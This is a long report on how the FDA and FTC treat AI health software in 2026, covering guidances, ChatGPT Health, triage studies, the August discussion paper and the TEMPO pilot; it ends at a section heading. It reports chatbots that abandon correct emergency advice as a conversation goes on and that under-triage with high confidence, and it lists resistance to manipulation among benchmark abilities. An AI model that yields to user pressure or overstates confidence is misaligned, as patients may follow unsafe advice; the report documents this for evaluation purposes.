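| What the doctor asks | Closest match in the guidance | Likely result |
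|---|---|---|
| Which treatments do guidelines list for this stage of heart failure? | Treatment options based on disease stage and guidelines | Not a device |
| Which antibiotic should this patient have? | One antibiotic, based on the patient's history | A device, but the FDA leaves it alone if only one is appropriate |
| Should this suspected stroke patient go to a major stroke center now? | A stroke triage program | A device under FDA oversight, because the decision is urgent |
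| What does this heart tracing show? | Software that analyzes an electrocardiogram | A device under FDA oversight, because it analyzes a pattern |

Device status depends on intended use, so a company is not necessarily responsible for every question a doctor asks. But if the assistant has a button for uploading heart tracings and interprets them in detail, a warning in the terms of use against relying on those interpretations probably won't persuade the FDA that the assistant isn't a device.

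Innolitics advises companies to limit what the software will do instead of just telling users how to behave. Its suggestions include filters that detect emergencies, refusals for some kinds of questions, and a clinician mode that only retrieves and cites documents. A company that is still unsure can formally ask the FDA whether its product is a device or seek feedback on how the criteria apply.

Strict limits would make an assistant easier to defend legally but less useful. A doctor whose clinical tool blocks questions about a possible stroke may ask a general chatbot instead, which might have worse sources and no clinical safeguards.

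## Health chatbots for the public

A patient can ask ChatGPT the same question that a doctor asks OpenEvidence, but the Cures Act exclusion for decision support covers only software for health care professionals. The FDA therefore states in its January guidance that software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device. One of its examples is an app that calculates a diabetic patient's insulin dose before a meal.

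Makary sounded very different when he spoke to Fox that month. He said "we're not going to outrun that lion" about software that is "simply providing information like ChatGPT or Google", according to Pharmaceutical Executive's *FDA Limits Regulations on Non-Medical Grade Wearable Fitness Devices* (2026). He added that the FDA would not shut a product down over one inaccurate result and that it should promote such products while guarding against "major safety concerns".

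This is a practical reason for leaving chatbots alone. Makary gave no legal one.

### Possible legal grounds

The FDA's sentence about patients is too broad when read alone. Software that does not qualify for the exclusion is a device only if it also has a medical intended use. A chatbot sold for recipes, homework and computer code arguably has no such use, even if some users ask it about chest pain. This is the best argument that Google's search engine and general-purpose chatbots are not devices, but it weakens as a company promotes its chatbot for health.

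The wellness exclusion applies to an AI coach that suggests an earlier bedtime or a longer walk, but it stops applying once the coach gives advice about a disease.

The FDA's older policies may cover some of the cases in between. The agency says they still apply to patient software, including its policy on device software and mobile medical apps. Under that policy, it does not enforce its device rules for some low-risk functions that may be devices, such as a symptom checklist that suggests possible conditions and advises when to see a doctor. A chatbot can do much the same in conversation, but unlike a checklist, it isn't limited to answers its maker wrote and can go from naming a condition to recommending a dose in its next reply. The new draft of this policy on the FDA's 2026 agenda would be a good place to address this difference.

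The last possibility is that the FDA has no particular legal ground and simply doesn't act. The federal government runs its own chatbot, America.gov. In *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, Gounder reports that it got some of a physician's 37 questions right and others wrong. It would be awkward for the FDA to pursue private companies whose chatbots answer the same questions.

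| Product or feature | Most plausible ground for leaving it alone | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| General chatbot answering an occasional health question | No medical intended use | The maker may also advertise it for health |
| AI coach for sleep and exercise | Wellness exclusion | Doesn't cover advice about a disease |
| Symptom checker | Older enforcement-discretion policy | The FDA can withdraw the policy |
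| Chatbot that interprets a user's medical records | Mostly inaction | The FDA has promised nothing |
| Insulin-dose calculator for patients | None | The FDA lists it as a device |

The Congressional Research Service points out that the wellness guidance does not specifically address AI products, so developers and consumers can't always tell whether it covers a wellness chatbot or the AI analysis that comes with a wearable. For instance, a wristband's blood pressure reading may be covered, but it is unclear whether an AI coach's commentary on that reading is.

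### ChatGPT and users' medical records

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health for a small group of users on 7 January 2026, the day after the FDA's announcement. More than 230 million people a week were already asking ChatGPT about health and wellness, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026). The company began offering the feature to adults across the United States on 23 July, and its *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) put the weekly number at over 300 million.

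Users can connect ChatGPT to their records from US hospital systems and to Apple Health, which passes on data from wearables such as WHOOP's and Oura's. ChatGPT can then compare a new laboratory result with earlier ones, summarize what has changed since the last appointment, or suggest a brisk walk after dinner because the user missed a workout. It also keeps a list of the user's conditions and medications. According to OpenAI's help page *Health in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may send updates unprompted when new records arrive or it detects a new trend in the Apple Health data.

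OpenAI has loosened one control since the US launch in July. At first, ChatGPT asked for permission by default before it used connected data. Since September, new connections follow the user's general plugin setting, which allows "low-risk actions" unless the user changes it. The feature launched for adults only, but the help page now has instructions for parents on turning it off for linked teen accounts.

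The suggested walk is ordinary wellness advice, but explaining a laboratory result is much harder to fit under the wellness policy. Suppose ChatGPT tells a user that his blood sugar result is in the range for prediabetes and that he should ask his doctor to repeat the test. The reply names a condition, relies on a diagnostic threshold and recommends clinical action, any of which could disqualify a wellness wristband. The FDA wrote those restrictions for products with sensors, so they may not strictly apply to ChatGPT, which only reads data from other companies' sensors. But the explanation would still have to serve a wellness purpose, and this one concerns a disease.

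If a wristband shares its blood pressure estimates through Apple Health, ChatGPT could call them abnormally high, which the wristband's own app may not do.

OpenAI says the feature is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment", but as in the WHOOP dispute, a disclaimer is only part of the evidence of intended use. OpenAI also says that physicians helped shape how urgently ChatGPT encourages people to see a clinician, and that its newer models are better at recognizing when someone may need urgent care. This is close to triage, the sorting of patients by how quickly they need care. It would be unreasonable to hold this against the company, because people will describe emergencies to any popular chatbot, and one that ignored them would be more dangerous.

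Researchers have tested a narrower tool in the Google Health App, a chatbot that helps people prepare for a doctor's appointment. They offered the trial to 5,960 US adults and compared two versions of the tool with a chatbot that had minimal instructions. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), users of the tool more often felt prepared and confident about what to ask, and clinicians rated its conversations as more comprehensive and about as safe. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so it doesn't show that a chatbot is better than a handwritten list. But helping people prepare is easier to defend than interpreting results, because the doctor still makes the diagnosis.

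### What the FDA's advisers said about AI therapists

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee met online on 6 November 2025, two months before the guidances came out, to advise the agency on AI therapists. By then the FDA had authorized more than 1,200 devices with AI, but none that used generative AI for mental health, according to its *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). The chair, Ami Bhatt, said at the start that the meeting would not focus on broadly available AI tools, which are the ones most people use.

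The FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee about a hypothetical prescription product, a language model that talks like a therapist, for adults with major depression who are not in therapy. The questions covered its benefits and risks, the safeguards and labeling it should have, the evidence its maker should produce before selling it, and how to monitor it afterwards. The agency then asked about riskier versions. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) contains the full questions.

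| Version of the AI therapist | The committee's advice |
|---|---|
| Prescription, for adults with diagnosed depression | It could widen access, but a clinician should first examine the patient and agree on a plan in case symptoms get worse |
| No prescription, for people already diagnosed | Consider it only for mild symptoms, with evidence as strong as for supervised use |
| No prescription, and it diagnoses depression itself | Much riskier, because current AI can't reliably rule out other illnesses or detect suicidal thoughts |
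| The same, for several conditions involving sadness | The riskiest of the versions for adults, requiring very strong evidence |
| For people aged 21 and under | Large pediatric trials and continuous clinician oversight, with strong discomfort about any use without a prescription |

For the prescription version, the committee wanted trials to compare the product with something better than a waiting list and to count the times it missed a patient in danger. It also wanted labels to state clearly that the user is talking to AI. One participant, Tom Maddox, doubted that reminders alone could overcome automation bias and suggested that regulators might have to limit what such systems may do.

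Speakers from outside the committee disagreed about wellness products. Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, whose app Ash helps people with stress and relationship problems, argued that such apps can remain low-risk under the existing rules. Diana Zuckerman, president of the research group NCHR, said the distinction between wellness tools and mental health devices is flawed because a vulnerable user may quickly go from a mild problem to a crisis. Her objection is stronger for chatbots than for apps limited to one activity, such as meditation, because a user can tell a chatbot about a bad week at work and then, in the same conversation, about wanting to die.

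The committee asked for precise definitions to separate therapy from wellness. The FDA did not provide any for chatbots in its January guidance.

### How ordinary people do with a chatbot's help

Even a chatbot that can give the right answer may not lead the user to it. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 UK adults written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what to do, with options ranging from staying home to calling an ambulance. Some participants used one of three language models. The others used whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

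When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using those models did so less than 34.5% and 44.2% of the time, respectively. They were significantly worse than the other participants at naming a relevant condition and no better at choosing what to do.

The conversations suggest why. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers examined closely, the user's first message left out important information. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds to three-quarters of conversations, but users often didn't include it in their final answers. The models were also inconsistent. When two people described a subarachnoid hemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words, one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

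The participants weren't ill, and the models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are now old. Nan (2026) cautions in *Generative AI and health misinformation* that findings from earlier models may overstate some failures of newer ones. A newer model may well ask better follow-up questions, but users still have to pick out the right advice and follow it.

### Missed emergencies

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, found that ChatGPT Health recommended less urgent care than the patient needed in 52% of emergencies. It told these patients to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department.

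That 52% is 33 of 64 answers, all to variations on only four written cases. Two described a severe asthma attack and two described diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The asthma cases accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. ChatGPT Health made no such error in a further 128 answers about strokes and other textbook emergencies.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the basic versions of the same four cases to six other models. The models under-triaged 17% of the time when they had to choose one of four letters, as in the original test. When they replied in ordinary prose to messages written the way a patient would write, the rate rose to 50%. But all of those failures were advice to get care the same day, which the scoring put in the same category as waiting 24 to 48 hours.

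So the 52% is not a reliable estimate of how often chatbots miss emergencies. The asthma result is still worrying, since ChatGPT Health got 28 of 32 answers wrong on a condition that can kill within hours. Ramaswamy and colleagues also found a fault in the chatbot's crisis banner, which links to a suicide hotline. The banner appeared all 16 times when a patient wrote that he had thought about taking a lot of pills, but never when the same message included normal laboratory results.

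Two other studies give under-triage rates for several chatbots. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* covers respiratory questions and includes ChatGPT-5.5. *Large language models for late-life depression* covers depression in older people.

| Chatbot | Respiratory questions | High-risk respiratory questions | Late-life depression |
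|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 4.7% | 8% | 10.0% |
| Gemini | 9.3% | 16% | 15.6% |
| Grok | 13.3% | 22% | Not tested |
| Doubao | Not tested | Not tested | 22.2% |

These rates are not obviously worse than those of software built for triage. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found under-triage rates between 2% and 17.2%, though the studies it reviewed defined under-triage differently. None of the studies reported a serious adverse event caused by the tools.

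Users can't easily tell which answers are bad. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots under-triaged 23 emergencies and reported high confidence every time. A chatbot may also abandon a correct first answer. *SIM-UT* (2026) used simulated patients to test health chatbots for South Africa, Kenya and India, and found that they recognized emergencies but then backed down as the conversation went on. The developers fixed this before releasing the new safety features or expanding the services, which is a good reason to test whole conversations.

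### Known harms and the case for access

There is no good count of people harmed by chatbot advice. One lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT broke California law by advising a man on treatment for his mental health struggles, and that the advice led to a crisis, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*. At the November meeting, researchers Agnew and Ong said that language models had reinforced delusions and were linked to real-world harm. Because makers of unregulated products don't have to report injuries, the lack of a count is weak evidence of safety.

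Many people who use health chatbots have no doctor to ask. Dullabh, Zott and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Generative AI Into Patient-Centered Clinical Decision Support*, argue that, for nonurgent problems, generative AI could help where clinicians are scarce, as in rural areas, and could overcome language barriers. They also warn that patients may mistake a confident tone for accuracy.

The best support for the access argument comes from mental health. Caroline Pearson of the Peterson Health Technology Institute, which evaluates digital health products, told the advisory committee that digital tools for depression and anxiety help most when people are getting no other care. Not all of those tools use generative AI, but Therabot, a generative AI therapy chatbot from Dartmouth, improved symptoms of both conditions in a randomized trial. Its developers trained it on expert-written material,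 and staff reviewed every message during the trial, so the result is little evidence of how a general chatbot would perform without supervision.

The scale of use makes both the risk and the benefit large. Suppose one in 1,000 of ChatGPT's 300 million weekly health users describes an emergency, and ChatGPT does as well as it did on the high-risk respiratory questions. Each week it would give 24,000 people advice that wasn't urgent enough, and about 252,000 people advice of roughly the right urgency. The one in 1,000 is a guess, and the balance depends on what these people would have done without a chatbot. Being told to call an ambulance might save someone who would otherwise have gone to bed, but it doesn't help someone who would have called one anyway.

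## The FDA's 2026 proposals for generative AI devices

Some generative AI products, such as an app whose maker claims it treats depression, remain medical devices on any reading of the January guidances. On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a 30-page discussion paper with 26 questions on how it might regulate these products, and it took comments until 19 October under docket FDA-2026-N-7874. The paper is the closest the agency has come to the AI framework that Makary promised in January.

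The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is a non-binding discussion paper. The agency states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and that it leaves open whether the FDA already has the legal power to do what the paper describes. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that many people had expected draft guidance, and that formal policy could now take months or years. The FDA released an earlier discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, and the key guidances followed years later.

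Individual clearances may show the FDA's thinking sooner. In 2020, the agency began accepting plans for future software changes, like the one in Apple's clearance, several years before Congress authorized them.

### The two axes

The FDA proposes to judge the risk of a generative AI function by how independently it acts and how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Harm ranges from limited to severe, and independence has four levels. The examples below are the FDA's, as Innolitics reports them, except the third, which is only an illustration.

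| What the software does | Example |
|---|---|
| Gives information without directing anyone | A cardiovascular risk score |
| Directs someone to act | Urging a patient to seek emergency care |
| Acts under a clinician's supervision | Preparing a prescription that a doctor must approve |
| Acts on its own | Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat |

A chatbot that tells a man with chest pain whether to go to the emergency department is at the second level of independence, because it only produces text. But the harm is severe, since he could die if it wrongly tells him to stay home, so the FDA places this kind of advice high on the grid. It places advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash low on the grid.

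Software that prescribes antibiotics for strep throat with no doctor involved is at the highest level of independence, but a test has already confirmed the infection and most mistakes would do limited harm. The FDA ranks it below software that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke on its own.

The strep software is much harder to compare with the chest-pain chatbot, because each is worse than the other on one axis and the FDA gives no rule for weighing the axes against each other. Covington adds that the agency doesn't say how much evidence each part of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to the three existing device classes.

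*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the grid to ISO 14971, the risk-management standard that device makers use, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. On this view, a product's independence is a proxy for probability, because nobody is there to catch an independent product's mistakes. The proxy is rough, since an autonomous program that is almost always right could hurt fewer people than an advisory program that often makes mistakes. But the FDA wants the grid to help decide how much testing a product needs, and at that stage nobody knows the product's error rate.

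Several details of the FDA's proposals concern chatbots. In the agency's view, adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't make an instruction less directive. A conversation that starts with general information can drift into telling the user what to do, so the FDA would look at realistic conversations as well as single replies. It would also count sending everyone to the emergency department as a harm. The agency is considering whether products for patients carry more risk because patients are less able to judge an answer, and it raises a similar question about generalist doctors who use software outside their specialty.

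### Testing software the way doctors are tested

The FDA proposes a "competency-based" evaluation for generative AI devices, in which the maker tests a range of the device's abilities, confirms them in more realistic settings, and checks them again after release. Nobody can test a chatbot on everything a patient might type, and the FDA points out that medical schools have the same problem with students. Digital Health Insights quotes the agency as writing that it "may be unreasonable to evaluate every conceivable input".

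The first stage is benchmarking, which means running the software on large sets of test cases outside patient care. The FDA lists ten things to test, though a product might need testing on only some of them.

| Ability | What testers would look for |
|---|---|
| Recognizing emergencies | Urging care too late, or when nobody needs it |
| Staying within its purpose | Giving in to manipulation, or refusing reasonable questions |
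| Admitting uncertainty | False confidence about disputed or outdated facts |
| Clinical knowledge | Missed drug interactions and contraindications |
| Gathering information | Failing to ask follow-up questions, or settling on a diagnosis too soon |
| Calculation | Wrong doses for a patient's weight or kidney function |
| Communication | Language that patients can't follow or that pressures them |
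| Consistency | Different answers when someone rewords the question |
| Fairness | Worse results for some groups, dialects or reading levels |
| Acting through other software | Failing to notice a tool's error, or to stop for human approval |

This list covers many of the failures researchers have already found in health chatbots. For example, a consistency test might have revealed that ChatGPT Health's suicide banner disappeared when the patient's message also contained normal laboratory results.

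The maker would have to test the finished product in the form people will use, not just the underlying language model. This is sensible because the same models gave quite different triage results when researchers changed the format of the question.

Benchmarks can also mislead. The FDA notes that a model may have seen a public test during training, that a test stops being useful once most models score near the top, and that a test's cases may not resemble real patients. Innolitics likes the idea of a common exam because reviewers could compare scores across products. It would have to stay partly secret or change often, or companies would train their models for it.

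The second stage is clinical confirmation. The FDA describes five approaches, in rising order of rigor. For the chest-pain chatbot they might work like this:

1. The company runs the chatbot on messages that real patients sent in the past.
2. The chatbot answers live messages, but nobody involved in the patient's care sees its replies. The FDA calls this shadow deployment.
3. Trained actors play patients with chest pain.
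4. Clinicians judge the chatbot's answers in real cases.
5. The company conducts a prospective study, possibly a randomized trial.

The FDA says not every product would need the fifth, a trial, but a trial is the most direct way to learn whether patients do what the chatbot tells them. In the British chatbot experiment, the models did far better alone than the people using them.

### How good is good enough

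Many medical questions have no single right answer, so the FDA needs something to compare the software with. According to Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026), the agency suggests using either a panel of qualified clinicians, whose consensus would represent the standard of care, or "a median clinician in practice".

These are quite different standards. About half of clinicians are better than the median one. A patient who can't get an appointment would be much better off with a median clinician, but a patient who would otherwise see a good specialist could end up worse off. An average score also doesn't show what kinds of mistakes were made, so software could match the median clinician's score and still occasionally make errors that hardly any clinician would make.

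The FDA wants these answers graded by people or systems independent of both the company and the developer of the underlying model, and it indicates that a grader could be a language model. Innolitics, a consultancy that builds such systems for clients, has pushed for using language models as graders since 2024. It suggests that a company could have people label 1,000 reports instead of 10,000 and use those to train an automated judge. This would mean less labeling, but two models from unrelated companies may have learned the same mistake from the same kind of text, so regular human checks on the judge would be essential.

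Lenz writes that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially verification and validation, which device makers already do, and that the new names may confuse people. She also notes that device makers normally specify what a product must do and derive the pass mark from that, but the FDA doesn't discuss how to write such a specification for software whose answers vary. She thinks the FDA should arguably have addressed this first.

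### Less evidence before release, more monitoring after

The FDA is considering whether to "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a generative AI device in return for more monitoring once people are using it. The monitoring could include repeating the original benchmarks, having independent clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and watching for a gradual decline in performance. The agency also asks whether other AI systems could do some of the supervising.

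Innolitics considers this the most important idea in the paper. The firm argues that a premarket study tests only one version of a product on one group of people, and costs enough to bankrupt a small company before its first sale. Monitoring, it says, catches failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics has a commercial interest in faster clearances, but its argument has some merit.

Rare errors illustrate the trade-off between testing a device before release and monitoring it afterward. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of 1,000. Clinicians would have to read about 3,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such error. A start-up may struggle to collect that many before release, while a product with 100,000 conversations a month produces them in a day. But in that month, about 100 people would get dangerous advice. If clinicians reviewed only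 300 of the month's conversations, there would be a 74% chance of their seeing none of the errors.

So the trade makes most sense where a mistake does limited harm, as with the strep software. With chest pain, patient deaths could be the first sign of a problem.

Lenz notes that an FDA guidance already lets data collected after release fill some gaps in the evidence, but that in her firm's experience the device center has been reluctant to allow this. She also thinks the monitoring ideas may require new legal powers, while the premarket ideas seem to fit within existing processes.

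Generative AI devices can also change without any action by their makers, because many run on a language model from another company, which may update it at any time. The FDA asks how device makers should detect such changes and which ones need its approval first. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes a range of options, from recording a change in the maker's own quality system to getting FDA authorization before making it. A plan that the agency approves in advance would fall between these two.

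The FDA also suggests a voluntary "master file", in which a model's developer would confidentially give the agency details such as where the training data came from, how the model tends to fail in health care, and what notice customers will get of updates. Device makers could refer to the file in their own applications, with the developer's permission, but it wouldn't authorize the model for any use. The FDA asks what would make the file useful when developers have "limited incentive to disclose". Medical device makers may be too small a market for a large AI company to file one, unless they start favoring models that have one.

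### What the comments asked for

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that they came from patients, health care providers and device companies.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business federation whose members include device makers and AI developers, supports the two axes but wants limits on how the FDA uses them. It asks for objective criteria and worked examples, because two companies could otherwise place similar products differently. It also doesn't want the grid to become an unofficial new classification system. Its best argument is that if a small change in wording moves a product into a much stricter category, companies will design products to avoid that category rather than to reduce risk. The FDA's 2022 position on single recommendations created the same problem.

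The Chamber also objects to the word "competency", which it thinks implies a general, human-like ability. It would rather have companies test specific tasks and report where the software fails. This is a good objection, because examiners can assume that a doctor who passes an exam also understands many related things they didn't ask about, but the same assumption may be wrong for software. However, the FDA's ten abilities are already fairly specific, so the disagreement may be more about the word than the tests.

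The Chamber is less convincing when it asks the FDA not to presume that products for patients are riskier. Patients are generally worse than doctors at spotting a wrong answer, and a presumption that a company can rebut with evidence seems reasonable. The Chamber is right, though, that a tool that prepares someone for an appointment is safer than one that changes a dose.

Provider groups were more concerned about who will be responsible. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that they want the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, arguing that the makers are best placed to evaluate them. Hospitals had taken the same position in late 2025, when the FDA asked about monitoring AI devices in general and received responses including the American Hospital Association's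 *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025).

Device makers resisted new monitoring duties in that earlier consultation. MedTech Dive reports that their lobbying group MDMA argued that "locked" AI models, which don't change by themselves, may not need monitoring after release, while models that keep learning might. That distinction works well for an older image-reading program but badly for a device built on another company's language model, because the supplier can update a model that the device maker may consider locked.

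The hospitals' position also has a weakness, because manufacturers responsible for monitoring could still depend on hospitals for much of the data. A manufacturer can rerun its benchmarks, but it may never learn that a patient followed bad advice and ended up in intensive care unless the hospital reports it.

Stakeholders had also disagreed earlier about whether the FDA needed new rules at all. *Stakeholders disagree over FDA’s regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that the device makers' association AdvaMed thought the agency's existing tools were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology said the FDA had to update its pathways.

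### Software that does a doctor's job

Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the FDA's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties. An exam that software passes by matching the median clinician closely resembles a medical license. In the United States, the states issue those licenses, and the FDA regulates products but not the practice of medicine.

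For example, the FDA could find the strep software safe and effective, but a state might still allow only licensed people to prescribe antibiotics. The company would then have an authorized product that it couldn't use as intended. If a state did let the software prescribe, a patient who was harmed might not know whether to complain to the FDA or the state medical board.

The FDA can fairly reply that it has long reviewed machines that do things doctors used to do. It can judge whether the software works and let the states decide who or what may prescribe. This position gets harder to defend as the software takes on more of a doctor's work, because the "intended use" of a device that can handle any medical complaint is nearly all of medicine.

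### The TEMPO pilot

While it considers these ideas, the FDA is already testing a version of the tradeoff between early evidence and later monitoring in TEMPO (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes), the pilot that Dexcom joined in July 2026. TEMPO is tied to ACCESS, a Medicare payment model for technology-supported care of chronic diseases.

Manatt's *Access Unlocked Part 2* (2025) explains that the FDA normally expects devices in ACCESS to be authorized for their intended use. For companies it selects for TEMPO, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce certain requirements, including premarket authorization and the rules for investigational devices. In return, the companies must collect and report data on patient outcomes. The FDA plans to select up to about ten manufacturers in each of four clinical areas, which cover metabolic, heart and kidney disease; musculoskeletal pain; and depression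 or anxiety.

The first four participants, by 21 August, are listed in Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA’s digital device pilot*:

| Company | Product | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Dexcom | Glucose monitoring with AI guidance | People with or at risk of prediabetes or type 2 diabetes |
| SonderMind | Smartphone app to go with therapy or medication | Adults 22 and over with moderate depression or anxiety |
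| Limbic | Unpacked, an AI voice agent that delivers cognitive behavioral therapy | Medicare patients with significant depression or anxiety |
| Cadence | HypertensionOS, which helps clinicians adjust blood pressure drugs | Adults with stage 2 hypertension |

The main safeguard is that the leniency applies only within ACCESS, so a company can't rely on it to sell a device for the same unauthorized use outside the program. According to Hogan Lovells, providers in ACCESS are also expected to send care plans and updates to the patient's referring physician. But the FDA says in *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) that it has not yet evaluated whether the devices are effective for the uses in the pilot. Patients should probably be told this before they sign up.

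Innolitics' *Early Lessons on What It Takes* describes Unpacked, one of the four, as the first generative AI device, as far as the author can tell, to do substantial clinical work in the United States with the FDA's explicit knowledge under such a pilot. Limbic has seven peer-reviewed papers, while the other three companies have published little about their study designs.

Unpacked is also hard to place in the FDA's new grid. Its voice agent only talks, which might make it a source of information, but therapy treats patients through talking, so the agent is delivering treatment. The possible harm is easier to classify, because a patient could die if the agent failed to notice that they were suicidal.

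The pilot is too new to have shown much, and its eventual results may be hard to interpret. Depression often eases with time, so if Limbic reports only on people who used Unpacked, an improvement won't show that the software caused it.

Outside TEMPO, the FDA has so far allowed generative AI only a small role. MedTech Dive wrote in September 2026 that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. That seems to overlook UpDoc, a product with a voice agent, which the FDA cleared in December 2025. But Innolitics describes UpDoc as a conversational interface around a fixed protocol, so it is a narrow exception.

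### Which products the proposals would reach

The August paper covers only devices, and Covington points out that the FDA doesn't explain there which generative AI functions are devices. Companies still have to consult the statute and the January guidances to determine that. The table gives the likely results for products like those in earlier sections.

| Product | Position after January | Would the August ideas apply? |
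|---|---|---|
| AI coach for sleep and exercise | Not a device | No |
| Assistant that lists guideline treatments for doctors and shows its sources | Not a device, if it meets all four criteria | No |
| Assistant that gives a doctor the only suitable antibiotic | A device that the FDA leaves alone | Probably not |
| General chatbot that interprets users' medical records | Unclear, and the FDA has not acted | Only if the FDA decides to treat it as a device |
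| AI therapist sold to treat depression | A device under FDA oversight | Yes |

The fourth row matters most. A small company that openly sells an AI therapist might have to test up to ten of its abilities and then pay for monitoring. ChatGPT, which far more people ask about their health, might face none of these requirements as long as the FDA doesn't treat it as a device. The proposals could make the more carefully built product more expensive and push some of its potential users toward ChatGPT.

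Arnold & Porter note that the paper and the decision-support guidance don't match exactly. The paper gives a cardiovascular risk score as an example of "non-directive" information, but in 2022 the FDA thought that risk scores directed doctors, and it still hasn't said that they meet the third criterion. Critics of the FDA's reading could now cite the agency's own paper.

TEMPO and the wellness policy may also overlap in practice. The Congressional Research Service reports that, according to the FDA, devices in the pilot may rely on both regulated and unregulated wearables. If a program that adjusts blood pressure drugs took its readings from a wellness wristband, estimates that the FDA has never reviewed would help set the dose, even though the wristband's maker is not allowed to advise anyone on treatment.

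## What still constrains products the FDA leaves alone

Suppose a wellness wristband shows a man with hypertension normal readings for a year, and then he has a stroke. The FDA never examined the band, and under its wellness policy it doesn't enforce the maker's duty to report injuries. But two other federal agencies, the states and the man may have some power over the company. If the product were software for doctors, malpractice law and the hospital's checks would matter too.

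### Advertising claims and the FTC

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices deceptive advertising, whether or not the product is a medical device. A company needs a reasonable basis for a claim before advertising it. NutraIngredients' *FTC order in TruHeight case signals scrutiny of height claims* (2026) quotes FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson as writing that health claims "are no different". TruHeight claimed that its supplements would make children taller, and Ferguson objected that it had relied on one company-sponsored study with "substantial flaws". The FTC alleged that the company lacked "competent and reliable scientific evidence", the usual standard for health claims.

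This standard could be harder to meet than the validation condition in the FDA's wellness policy, which sets no minimum for the size or quality of a test.

The closest precedent for a blood pressure wearable is the FTC's case against Aura Labs, which sold a phone app called Instant Blood Pressure. Users covered the phone's camera with a finger and held the base of the phone over their heart. According to the FTC, Aura claimed the app was as accurate as a cuff, when its readings were significantly less accurate, and sold more than $600,000 worth in a year. Aura settled in 2016. The court order barred it from making unsupported health claims and imposed a judgment of $595,945, but suspended payment because Aura and its founder couldn't afford it.

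Similar apps stayed on sale, some labeled as pranks. When Consumerist asked why (*Pressing Your Phone Camera Against Your Finger Will Not Measure Your Blood*, 2016), the FTC answered that it had limited resources and had made an example of one of the most popular apps.

The FTC can also demand evidence without going to court. Frankfurt Kurnit's *AI-Powered Detection App Gets FTC Scrutiny* describes the FTC's inquiry into HeHealth, which claimed its AI app could detect more than ten sexually transmitted infections with over 94% accuracy. FTC staff ordered the company to substantiate its claims and later closed the inquiry with a letter.

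Aura and HeHealth both made bold claims about accuracy. The FDA's wellness policy forbids claims of clinical accuracy, so a company that follows it gives the FTC less to challenge. The FTC could argue that showing a blood pressure figure implies the figure is roughly right, but that case is harder to make than the one against Aura.

A 2026 court decision may also slow the FTC down. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out an FTC order about TurboTax advertising and held that the agency must bring false-advertising cases in federal court, not before its own judge. The ruling applies only in that circuit, but Simpson Thacher expects companies elsewhere to raise the same objection (*The Ad Standard Monthly Update April 2026*, 2026).

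### Health data

The FTC also enforces the Health Breach Notification Rule, which requires many health apps to tell users when their data is breached, including when it is shared without permission. GoodRx agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty, and the fertility app Premom settled allegations that it had broken the rule, according to BenefitsPRO's *New FTC rule requires digital health apps to notify users* (2024).

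On 9 September 2026 the FTC withdrew a 2021 policy statement that had applied the rule to health apps and fitness trackers. But a binding 2024 update to the rule still covers health apps, an FTC spokesperson told CyberScoop (*FTC rescinds policy statement requiring health apps to notify customers*).

The FTC may now prefer legal grounds other than the breach rule. On 29 July 2026 it sued the telehealth company Hims & Hers for deception, alleging that the company had shared customers' health information with advertising platforms after promising to keep it private. The complaint doesn't use the breach rule. Venable's *FTC and States Take Action Against Hims & Hers* (2026) contrasts this with similar cases under the Biden administration. Cases on either ground protect privacy, so they wouldn't help the man with the wristband, whose readings may have been wrong but kept private.

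### The Consumer Product Safety Commission

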